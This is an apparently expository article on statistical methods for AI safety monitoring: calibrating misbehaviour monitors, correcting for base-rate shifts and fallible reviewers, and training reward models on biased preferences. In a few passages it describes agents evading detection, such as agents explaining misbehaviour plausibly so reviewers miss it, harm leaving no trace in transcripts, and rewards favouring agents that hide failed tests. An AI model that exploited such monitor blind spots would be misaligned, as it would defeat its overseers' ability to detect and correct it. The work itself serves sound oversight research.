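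Experts first label a random sample. For each possible cutoff, the developer uses this sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the errors that would enter the dataset from accepting all machine labels with uncertainty up to that level. The developer sets the cutoff at the lowest level where the bound exceeds the limit, and experts label everything from there up. Only one of these bounds has to hold. Raising the cutoff can never reduce the number of errors, so the procedure goes wrong only if the bound is too low at the first level where the true error exceeds the limit.

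With an error limit of 5%, using GPT-4o to label three sets of news texts saved 14%, 28% and 18% of the expert work. Without any experts, between 19% and 38% of its labels would have been wrong. The simpler method of accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% led to 10% errors on one of the sets. The method with an error limit saves more work when the model's stated uncertainty is higher for wrong labels than for correct ones. Recalibrating GPT-4o's uncertainty separately for five groups of news sources raised the saving on one dataset from 14% to 17%. Learning which articles to give to GPT-4o and which to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, together with a new uncertainty score, raised it to 42%.

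For a monitor, the error limit should apply to missed cases rather than total errors. In the running example, marking the bottom two bands "no misbehaviour" and the top band "misbehaviour" produces 300 errors, or 3%, and leaves only the 1,200 transcripts in the 0.80 band for experts. But 200 of those errors are missed cases, a fifth of all the misbehaviour. At a base rate of 1%, a developer could meet the 5% limit by marking every transcript harmless. Candès and colleagues' method works with other measures of error, so a developer can count only missed cases and set a much lower limit for them.

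### When the base rate changes

A calibrated probability depends on how common misbehaviour was in the calibration set. If the base rate changes but the scores of misbehaving and harmless transcripts are distributed as before, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of new base rate / odds of old base rate),

where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). In the 0.80 band, a probability of one third corresponds to odds of 0.5. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, its odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, which is a factor of 11. The new odds are 0.045, and the probability is 4.3%.

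| Average score | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 27% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 4.3% | 33% | 53% |
| 0.40 | 1.6% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

With Platt scaling, the developer makes this correction by adding the logarithm of the factor to b. The same correction is needed when the developer has chosen the mix of positives and negatives in the calibration set. For example, a set of 100 known cases of misbehaviour and 100 harmless transcripts has a base rate of 50%. A probability of 80% calibrated on that set should be corrected to 31% if only 10% of transcripts in deployment contain misbehaviour. Labeling more transcripts from the high-scoring bands requires no correction, because it doesn't change the share of misbehaviour at each score.

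The developer can estimate the new base rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which relies on a similar assumption. A threshold set for recall needs no adjustment, because it depends only on the scores of positive transcripts. But both the adjusted probabilities and the recall threshold become unreliable if agents start to misbehave in ways that the monitor scores differently.

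## What biased reference labels do to a calibration

Every method so far has treated the reviewers' labels as correct, but in the running example some of them are wrong. The reviewers catch 70% of the misbehaviour and clear 98% of the harmless transcripts, so they would report a rate of 8.8% when the true rate is 10%. Their errors carry over into the corrected rate, its margin of error and the monitor's measured accuracy.

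### The corrected rate is the reviewers' rate

Suppose that the labeled transcripts are a random sample of the population whose rate the developer wants to know. Human labels alone, PPI, PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen then all take the form given earlier,

estimate = y + λ × (p − c),

where y is the share of labeled transcripts that the reviewers mark as misbehaviour, and p and c are the monitor's flag rates on the unlabeled and labeled transcripts. As the samples grow, p and c approach the same value, because they describe one monitor on one population. Their difference shrinks to zero, so the choice of λ stops mattering and every estimate approaches the limit of y. That limit is r, the share that the reviewers would mark if they read everything. In the example r is 8.8%, so the correction moves the monitor's 17% to 8.8% instead of 10%.

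Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the remaining bias as

r − π = (1 − Sp_H) × (1 − π) − (1 − Se_H) × π.

Here false accusations add 1.8 percentage points and missed cases subtract 3.0, for a net error of −1.2 points. The two would cancel at a base rate of 6.25%, and below that rate false accusations outweigh missed cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, these reviewers would report 2.07%, about twenty times the true rate, and every estimator calibrated on their labels would give the same figure.

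A more efficient estimator does not remove the bias from human labels. Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth in their proof that PPI++ has the lowest possible variance. The proof still holds when reviewers are fallible, but PPI++ then estimates the rate implied by the reviewers' labels, which may differ from the true rate.

### Narrower intervals around the wrong number

With 400 labels from these reviewers and no monitor, the 95% interval runs on average from 6.0% to 11.6%, which includes the true rate of 10%. With 4,000 labels, it narrows to about 7.9% to 9.7% and excludes the true rate. Over many repetitions, the 400-label interval would contain the true rate about 84% of the time, and the 4,000-label interval about 24% of the time.

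The estimate's typical error, counting both bias and chance, falls from 1.9 to 1.3 points. But the margin the developer reports falls further, from 2.8 to 0.9 points, because it covers only the variation expected if the same reviewers labeled another random sample. Beyond about 560 labels, the bias is larger than the standard error, and more labels mostly make the developer more confident in a wrong number. Adding a good monitor has the same effect, because it shrinks the margin but not the bias.

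A developer who knew the reviewers' error rates could solve the formula above for π. Choi and colleagues point out that the developer has to estimate these rates too, and that uncertainty about them limits the precision of the result no matter how many more outputs are audited.

### How good the monitor appears to be

Reviewer errors also distort the monitor's measured sensitivity and specificity. The size and even the direction of the distortion depend on whether the monitor and the reviewers make their mistakes on the same transcripts. If their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed one party's mistake says nothing about the other's, the 10,000 transcripts divide like this on average:

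| | Reviewers mark it | Reviewers clear it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 578 | 1,122 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 302 | 7,998 | 8,300 |
| Total | 880 | 9,120 | 10,000 |

A developer who treats the reviewers' labels as correct calculates a sensitivity of 578/880, or 0.66, and a specificity of 7,998/9,120, or 0.88. The true values are 0.80 and 0.90. Of the 302 apparent misses, only 140 are real. The other 162 are harmless transcripts that the reviewers mislabelled as misbehaviour and the monitor correctly did not flag. The 1,122 apparent false alarms include 240 cases of misbehaviour that the reviewers overlooked.

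Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. They call the older test an *imperfect reference standard*. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives the resulting errors in both patient counts and proportions. For independent errors, the result for sensitivity is

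apparent sensitivity = V × Se + (1 − V) × (1 − Sp),

where V is the share of the reference's positive verdicts that are right, here 700/880 or 0.80. The apparent value is therefore a mixture of the monitor's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Youden's J always shrinks, by the factor

k = J_H × π(1 − π) / (r(1 − r)),

where J_H is the reviewers' own J, 0.68. In the example k is 0.76, and the monitor's J appears to be 0.53 instead of 0.70.

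Shared errors work in the opposite direction. Suppose that the monitor still catches 800 cases, but these now include all 700 that the reviewers catch. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 0.82. If it also flags every harmless transcript that the reviewers accuse, its apparent sensitivity is 1.00. The table shows the full range of possibilities for the same monitor and the same reviewers:

| Overlap between the monitor's and reviewers' errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement |
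|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 0.57 | 0.87 | 84% |
| Independent | 0.66 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Monitor catches every case they catch | 0.82 | 0.89 | 89% |
| It also flags everyone they wrongly accuse | 1.00 | 0.91 | 92% |

The monitor's true sensitivity is 0.80 and its true specificity is 0.90 in every row. High agreement with the reference labels can therefore come from shared errors as well as from accuracy. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases of this kind for diagnostic models tested against labels from a language model.

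*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of the same effect, in which the reference test detects only half of the patients with the disease but never gives a false positive. At a prevalence of 20%, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if the two tests make errors independently. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 96%. The reference test also misses most of the patients that the new test misses, and the sensitivity calculation includes only patients that the reference test detects.

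Reviewer error can also make a better monitor look worse. A perfect monitor would flag only 80% of the transcripts that the reviewers mark, because the other 20% are harmless. Judged against the reviewers' labels, it would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. A monitor that copied the reviewers' verdicts would score 1.00 on both measures while missing 30% of the misbehaviour. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a paper on reporting diagnostic studies, warns that counting correct diagnoses as errors in this way distorts calculations of whether a test is worth its cost.

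These distortions can affect the decision whether to use a monitor. The monitor's squared correlation with correct labels is 0.31, which lies between Arawjo's two thresholds. With these reviewers' labels, it is 0.16 if errors are independent and 0.47 if the monitor shares as many of the reviewers' errors as possible. Someone following Arawjo's rules of thumb would reject the monitor in the first case and use it in the second.

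### Correcting for known reviewer errors

If the reviewers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the monitor's, algebra can recover the monitor's true sensitivity. A correction that Staquet and colleagues proposed for medical tests amounts to

Se = (b − (1 − Sp_H) × p) / (r − (1 − Sp_H)),

where b is the share of transcripts that both the monitor and the reviewers mark. The numerator works out at J_H × π × Se and the denominator at J_H × π, so the reviewers' errors cancel. In the independent case this gives (0.0578 − 0.0034) / 0.068 = 0.80, which is correct. If the monitor catches every case that the reviewers catch, b is 0.0718 and the formula gives 1.006, an impossible sensitivity. A weaker overlap would give a wrong answer below 1, with nothing to alert the developer.

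*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction in simulations. It recovered the true values when the errors of the new test and the reference were independent or nearly so, whichever was more accurate, and failed otherwise. Even with independent errors, it could give impossible values when the prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions.

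The reason is that the denominator gets close to zero. For the reviewers in the running example, it would be 0.0068 at a base rate of 1%, while the standard error of r from 400 labels would be 0.0081, so a developer could easily divide by zero or a negative number.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy with an assumed sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.91. Measured directly against the biopsy, the cell test had a sensitivity of 0.65. The correction raised this to 0.89, while Brenner's method lowered it to 0.50, and the 95% intervals of the two corrected figures did not overlap. Brenner's method did worse in the simulations, which favours 0.89. But that figure assumes that the biopsy and the cell test make errors independently. If their errors could be correlated in any way, the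 same patient counts would fit any sensitivity between 0.37 and 0.94.

### When the calibration set has a different base rate

Reviewer error does more damage when the calibration set has a different base rate from the transcripts of interest. Developers often enrich a calibration set with suspicious cases, because a random sample contains so few. Suppose half the transcripts in the set contain misbehaviour of the usual kinds, the same reviewers label them all, and their errors are independent of the monitor's. The reviewers label 36% of the set as misbehaviour. Measured against their labels, the monitor has an apparent sensitivity of 0.78 and an apparent specificity of 0.74.

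Rogan–Gladen was the one estimator that stayed correct when the base rate changed. Here the developer applies it to the 17% of ordinary transcripts that the monitor flags:

(0.17 − 0.26) / 0.52 = −0.18.

The estimated rate of misbehaviour is minus 18%. Lee and colleagues' procedure limits estimates to the range from 0 to 1, so it would report zero.

The trouble comes from transcripts that the reviewers wrongly clear. In the enriched set, 23% of the transcripts they clear contain misbehaviour. The monitor flags most of these, and each flag counts as a false alarm, which raises the apparent false-alarm rate to 26%. Among ordinary transcripts, only 3% of those the reviewers clear contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 17% of all transcripts. The correction applies the 26% rate to these ordinary transcripts, so it subtracts more false alarms than there are flags.

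PPI gives 8% on the same data, which is close to the truth only because two errors nearly cancel. The change in base rate alone would raise its estimate by 12 points, and the reviewers' errors in the enriched set lower it by 14.

The monitor's true error rates are the same in both sets of transcripts, as Rogan–Gladen requires, but the developer has only the apparent ones, and these depend on how many of the reviewers' verdicts are right. That share varies with the base rate. At 1% only 26% of the transcripts that the reviewers mark contain misbehaviour, compared with 97% in the enriched set:

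| Base rate of calibration set | Reviewers report | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 22.4% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 36.0% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows the same dependence on prevalence in simulations. Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J are independent of prevalence only when the reference is perfect, although researchers often choose them for that independence. Foody also found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could score high on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular summary of accuracy.

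The general formula for the error follows from the common form of the estimators. A change in the true rate from π_cal to π_new moves the flag rate by J × (π_new − π_cal). Rogan–Gladen divides this by the apparent J, which is k × J, so with independent errors it approaches

r_cal + (π_new − π_cal) / k,

where r_cal is the reviewers' rate in the calibration set. With perfect reviewers, r_cal equals π_cal and k is 1, which leaves π_new. With fallible reviewers, the estimate starts from the wrong rate and exaggerates every change. It no longer matches even what the reviewers would say about the new transcripts.

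An ordinary change from month to month is enough to cause trouble. If the calibration comes from a month with 10% misbehaviour, the estimates in later months are:

| True rate now | Reviewers would report | Rogan–Gladen, correct labels | Rogan–Gladen, reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.7%, reported as 0 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The first row is the most worrying for safety, because the developer would conclude that misbehaviour had disappeared when one transcript in fifty still contained it.

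### Biases that cancel in a comparison

Developers often care less about a rate than about which of two agents misbehaves more. Part of the reviewers' bias then cancels. If the reviewers have the same error rates on both agents, and each agent has its own calibration set, then

r_A − r_B = J_H × (π_A − π_B).

When the same reviewers label two agents' transcripts, their tendency to accuse harmless ones cancels out of the difference between the agents' measured misbehaviour rates. The difference shrinks but keeps its sign. Agents with true rates of 20% and 10%, for example, appear to have rates of 15.6% and 8.8%. Ratios are distorted more, especially at low rates. If a new safety measure halved misbehaviour from 2% to 1%, the reviewers would see a fall of only about a fifth, from 3.4% to 2.7%.

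A bias that differs between the agents does not cancel. Suppose the agent with the 20% rate explains its actions so plausibly that the reviewers catch only 30% of its misbehaviour. Its reported rate is then 7.6%, and it looks safer than the agent that misbehaves half as often. Whenever the reviewers' sensitivity on the first agent is below 36%, the reported rates rank the two agents in the wrong order. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the *trajectories* it reads (the records of an agent's steps), so a developer cannot in general apply error rates measured on one agent to another. The same is true of human reviewers, who also find some agents easier to read than others.

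Sharing one Rogan–Gladen calibration between the agents adds a further error. If the calibration set comes from the agent with the 10% rate, the estimated gap is 13.1 points instead of 6.8, while the true gap is 10. Comparing J across models, as Fiedler recommends, can also mislead when reviewers err. For agents with base rates of 1% and 10%, the monitor's apparent J is 0.18 and 0.53, although it treats both agents identically. When J really does differ, a shared calibration can bias the comparison more than using the raw rates, as it did in Fiedler's simulations with a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other.

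Comparing two monitors on the same labeled transcripts is safer, as long as both err independently of the reviewers. Each monitor's J then shrinks by the same factor k, so ranking them by J still gives the right order, but ranking them by sensitivity may not. At a base rate of 1%, apparent sensitivity depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 would appear to catch 40% of the misbehaviour, while the better monitor in the running example would appear to catch only 28%.

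If only one of the monitors shares the reviewers' blind spots, the ranking by J can also reverse. At the usual base rate of 10%, a second monitor that catches exactly the 70% of misbehaviour that the reviewers catch, and raises as many false alarms as the first, has an apparent sensitivity of 0.82. The first monitor really catches 80%, but its apparent sensitivity is 0.66 and its apparent J is also lower. A monitor trained on earlier labels from the same reviewers could easily have this unfair advantage. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, note that an imperfect reference can bias every common measure of relative accuracy, including differences, ratios and odds ratios.

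### What a calibration set alone cannot reveal

A developer might hope to detect reviewer error from the calibration set itself, since it shows every combination of verdicts. But with one reviewer verdict per transcript, the four counts contain only three independent pieces of information, because they have to add up to the total. Even if all errors are independent, there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates each for the monitor and the reviewers. Very different situations can therefore produce exactly the same counts. Each row of this table predicts the same 578, 1,122, 302 and 7,998 transcripts:

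| Possible situation | Base rate | Reviewers' sensitivity and specificity | Monitor's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never err | 8.8% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.88 |
| Running example | 10% | 0.70, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Monitor never errs | 17% | 0.34, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Reviewers miss over half but never accuse falsely | 20% | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.95 |

Labeling a million more transcripts in the same way would give more precise estimates of the four proportions but would not rule out any of the four rows. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that PPI and related methods need no assumptions about how the AI errs but require correct labels, and that anyone without correct labels has to assume something about the errors.

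The assumption that errors are independent is hard to check. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines whether an outside reference shares the errors of the panel of judges that developers compare with it. If all the scores are *ordinal* (ranked categories such as grades), the data cannot determine the correlation between the reference's errors and the judges', however many references there are. With continuous references, the correlation can be estimated under a particular statistical model, but both real panels in the paper, one of humans and one of language models, failed the preliminary test of whether that model fits.

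Outside evidence about the reviewers can narrow the range. If a separate test showed their sensitivity to be at least 0.60 and their specificity at least 0.97, a reported rate of 8.8% would put the true rate between 6.0% and 14.7%, without any assumption about the monitor. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives similar bounds for panels of language models, whose shared training data can make their errors depend on each other in unknown ways. The gap between the bounds comes from what the developer doesn't know about the raters, so more labels from the same raters would not narrow it.

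Even accurate reviewers may be labeling the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth, distinguishes whether a reference is independent of the data given to the AI, whether it is accurate, and whether it captures the condition of interest. When dentists label the same X-ray that the AI reads, their labels can show whether the AI finds dark areas in the image, but not whether it finds disease that the image doesn't show. Similarly, a monitor and its reviewers usually read the same transcript. If an agent did something harmful that left no trace in the transcript, both would label it harmless, and the calibration set would count the monitor's verdict as correct.

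## Training reward models on few and biased preferences

Biased labels shift a measurement by a fixed amount, but the error they cause in a reward model grows as training continues. This is because training favors the outputs with the highest scores, and some of those outputs score highly because of the bias.

### What pairwise choices reveal

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

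P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The difference r_A − r_B is the log-odds that raters choose A over B. Raters choose A 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

These probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities. If an answer about tax scores 7 and a poem scores 4, the tax answer isn't necessarily better.

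The size of a score difference reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over another, so it can mislead when a developer pools raters with different tastes. Suppose 60% of raters favour a short answer over a long one by a score difference of 2, and the other 40% favour the long answer by the same margin. Together they choose the short answer 58% of the time, so the pooled model learns a difference of 0.3, which is nearly a tie. It would learn the same difference if every rater were almost indifferent. The result also depends on how many labels each group supplies. If the second group supplied 60% of the labels, the pooled model would favour long answers.

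### Random errors and a shared lean

Suppose raters record the wrong choice at random in a fraction ε of comparisons. Then

observed share = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true share.

If ε is 0.1, a true score difference of 2 appears as 1.4, and a difference of 4 appears as 2.0. No difference can appear larger than 2.2. Random errors therefore shrink score differences, but they don't change which of two answers scores higher as long as ε is below one half. They matter more when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because smaller score differences then change the model less. A developer can compensate by weakening the penalty.

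A bias that all raters share changes which answer scores highest. Suppose raters choose answers according to quality + 0.3 × length. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same formula, and more labels only make its estimate of the 0.3 more precise.

To see the effect, let quality and length vary independently among a model's answers, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The reward has a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so its correlation with quality is 1/√1.09, or 0.96. Most developers would be delighted with that. Now let the model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the reward's correlation with each feature gives the average change:

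- Quality rises by 1.77 × 0.96 = 1.7 standard deviations.
- Length rises by 1.77 × 0.29 = 0.5 standard deviations.

A perfect reward would have raised quality by 1.77 without changing length. The raters' bias reduces quality only slightly, but it makes answers noticeably longer for no benefit. If the raters instead favoured flattery, or agents that hide their failed tests, the side effect could matter far more than the lost quality.

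Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons that they held out of training. If the same raters labeled those comparisons, the check can't reveal the raters' bias. Suppose the raters always pick the answer with the higher value of quality + 0.3 × length. A reward model that learns this rule predicts 100% of their held-out choices. A reward equal to true quality predicts only 91%, because the raters pick the worse answer in 9% of pairs. A developer who compared the two on held-out accuracy would therefore choose the biased one.

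### Subtracting the effect of length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) removes length bias from a reward model's scores after training, without new labels. For each answer, the method takes the answers closest to it in length and fits a straight line of reward against length, giving the nearest answers the most weight. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the reward expected at the answer's length from the actual reward, so the corrected score measures how the answer compares with others of similar length.

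In the example above, the fitted line has a slope of 0.3, and subtracting it recovers quality exactly, but only because quality and length are independent there. If longer answers really are better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, the slope becomes 0.8, and subtracting it removes some real quality along with the bias. The reward's correlation with quality falls from 0.98 to 0.87, and best-of-16 sampling raises quality by 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1.7. A developer can't tell from rewards and lengths alone how much of the slope is bias, and can find out only with labels from people who don't share the bias.

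### Adjusting for each rater's scale

Some datasets contain ratings from 0 to 100 as well as choices, and people use such scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the pooled reward model unchanged and fits a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset.

A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's slope towards the average slope. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 6, τ² is 4, and one rater's own estimate is 10. If V is 12, the weight is 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 7. With more ratings, V might fall to 1, which would give a weight of 0.8 and an adjusted slope of 9.2. The method adjusts the offsets in the same way.

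Raj tested this on PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models, using 1,394 raters. The typical error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with the adjustment towards the average, which reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the single line. Adjusting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%. The method did worse than the single line with about three ratings per rater and better from five onward, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match the single line. It increased the error for 28% of raters. Knowing raters' age, education or politics could not replace having their own ratings.

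The results were less stable on other data. In a test on coherence ratings grouped by prompt instead of by rater, the method cut the error by 42% with one base model but more than doubled it with two others.

Multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes the order of two answers for a given rater. Raj proves that the method therefore can't improve pairwise accuracy or change which answer best-of-n sampling selects. In the experiment, accuracy was 68.3% both before and after the adjustment. An offset also cancels when one rater compares two answers, so most of the gain is in absolute ratings. The adjustment can't remove a bias towards long answers, but it is useful when a developer combines ratings from different people or when training depends on the size of the reward.

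### Training a judge on the spread of opinion

When 70% of people prefer one answer, a judge trained on the majority verdict learns only that this answer wins. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the percentage. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels:

- For 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, they trained the judge to reproduce the observed share directly.
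- For 50,000 prompts with one label each, they used reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability and y is 1 or 0 depending on the label.

The second method works even though no single label contains a percentage. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a judge that outputs 0.7 gets an average score of 0.79, while one that outputs 1 gets 0.70. Whatever the true share is, outputting it gives the highest average score over many labels.

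With the open model Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the mean squared error in the stated share was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten labels per prompt. When the two answers swapped places, the single-label judge gave the same verdict 89% of the time and the ten-label judge 84%. This fits the earlier result that one label on each of many items usually beats several labels on a few. But the two groups also differed in training method, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having more prompts. Simple temperature scaling reached a mean squared error of 0.084, and its expected calibration error was slightly lower than the best new judge's.

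Gemini-2.5-Flash generated the opinions by playing randomly chosen personas, which may not disagree the way people do. On 1,000 comparisons labeled by three human experts, the judge trained on single labels agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time. The judge trained on ten labels per prompt agreed 69% of the time, or 72% if it reasoned before answering. Even a judge that matched human opinion perfectly would reproduce any bias that people share.

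### Correcting cheap labels during training

A developer with a few hundred human comparisons can have a language model label many thousands more. The idea behind PPI also works on a *gradient*, the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine three gradients at each training step:

update = a × G_human + b × G_cheap + (1 − a − b) × G_both.

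G_human uses the human labels, G_cheap uses cheap labels on other comparisons, and G_both uses cheap labels on the comparisons that people also labeled. With a = 1, this is PPI++ applied to gradients, and b corresponds to λ. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average, but the number of human labels sets a lower limit on its variance.

The new method allows a to fall below 1. This introduces a bias of (1 − a) × B, where B is the average difference between the cheap and the human gradient. If cheap labels are plentiful, the best choice is

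a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human labels in the step and S is the part of their variance that the cheap labels can't explain. If B² equals S/n, a is one half and the mean squared error is half that of the unbiased method. If B² is nine times as large, a is 0.9 and the error falls by only 10%. Frankel and colleagues estimate the best a and b during training.

The main test used a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. It kept between 1% and 10% of the reference labels and simulated cheap labels for the rest by flipping some of the correct ones at random. When 1% of the reference labels were kept and a fifth of the cheap labels were wrong, the reward model was 77% accurate, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the reference labels alone. However, random flips mostly shrink the differences between scores, so this test doesn't cover the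 most damaging kind of error.

A second test used small reward models as labelers, whose errors clustered in particular styles. With a labeler that agreed with 82% of the reference labels, the new method reached 76% accuracy and the unbiased correction reached 72%. The labeler was more accurate than the reward model it helped train, which had only its last layer trainable. A labeler with random weights, which agreed with the reference labels half the time, still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Such labels carry almost no information about preferences, so part of the gain probably comes from something else.

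The method also improved *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With 5% of the reference labels it reached 72% accuracy, compared with 68% for training on 30% of the reference labels alone. A language model had produced the "human" labels in that experiment. This doesn't invalidate the comparison of methods, but the experiment doesn't show how well they work with human preferences. As with a measured rate, the correction doesn't remove any bias that the human labelers share.

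### Labeling where the reward model fails

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used their human labels to find a reward model's mistakes. In each of eight rounds, they trained the model on comparisons labeled by language models and tested it on comparisons that people had verified. They then retrieved similar comparisons from a pool of public data, eight for each test comparison the model got wrong and two for each one it got right with 75% confidence. Language models labeled these new comparisons, guided by similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

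The team then used the resulting reward models to filter a much larger collection, keeping 26 million of 40 million comparisons. Their best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. On the hardest part of a benchmark that tests whether style distracts a reward model from substance, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, while none of the older models in that comparison exceeded 63%. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the initial data had brought no improvement.

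Two smaller, single-round experiments show where the improvement came from. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The guidance and tools that annotators had also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the initial reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with guidelines written for each comparison, and 3.2 with search engines, code execution and AI assistants. This suggests that a developer with a small budget should pay for better-informed labels before paying for more of them.

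AI assistance may also have biased the annotators' labels towards a model's errors, and better benchmark scores can't rule this out if the benchmark labels contain the same errors. The search for mistakes also can't reveal a bias that the reward model and the verified labels share.

### Why calibration decays during training

Raters label the outputs that exist at the time, but training then changes the outputs. In the length example, suppose training has eliminated most bad answers, so that the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.3 while length varies as before. The reward formula stays the same, but its correlation with quality falls from 0.96 to 0.71, and the raters pick the worse answer in 25% of pairs instead of 9%. Another round of best-of-16 sampling raises length by 1.2 standard deviations and quality by only 0.4 of its original standard deviation.

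In this example quality still rises slowly, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it can also fall. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human labels were too expensive for so many measurements. They then trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. When they optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the gold score first rose and then declined while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimization*.

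To measure how far training had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the trained model produces outputs with the same probabilities as the starting model and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as its square root, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance.

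They also show that independent, normally distributed errors in the reward can slow the rise in true quality but can't reverse it, so something else must cause the decline. One plausible cause is that the reward model extrapolates beyond its labeled answers. If few of those were extremely long, it may have learned that longer is better without any examples of extra length making an answer worse.

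The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, similarly rose and then fell with DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

How far can a developer safely train with a given number of labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the average improvement in true reward:

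improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this simplified model the labels reveal nothing about the others. With p = 0.1, increasing the number of comparisons from 4,000 to 400,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations. The paper recommends letting K grow by the same amount as log(pM), so a hundred times as many labels justify increasing K by only about 4.6.

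In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97–99% of the variation. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the results cover scarce and noisy labels but not biased ones. With biased raters, the ceiling would apply to the reward they perceive.

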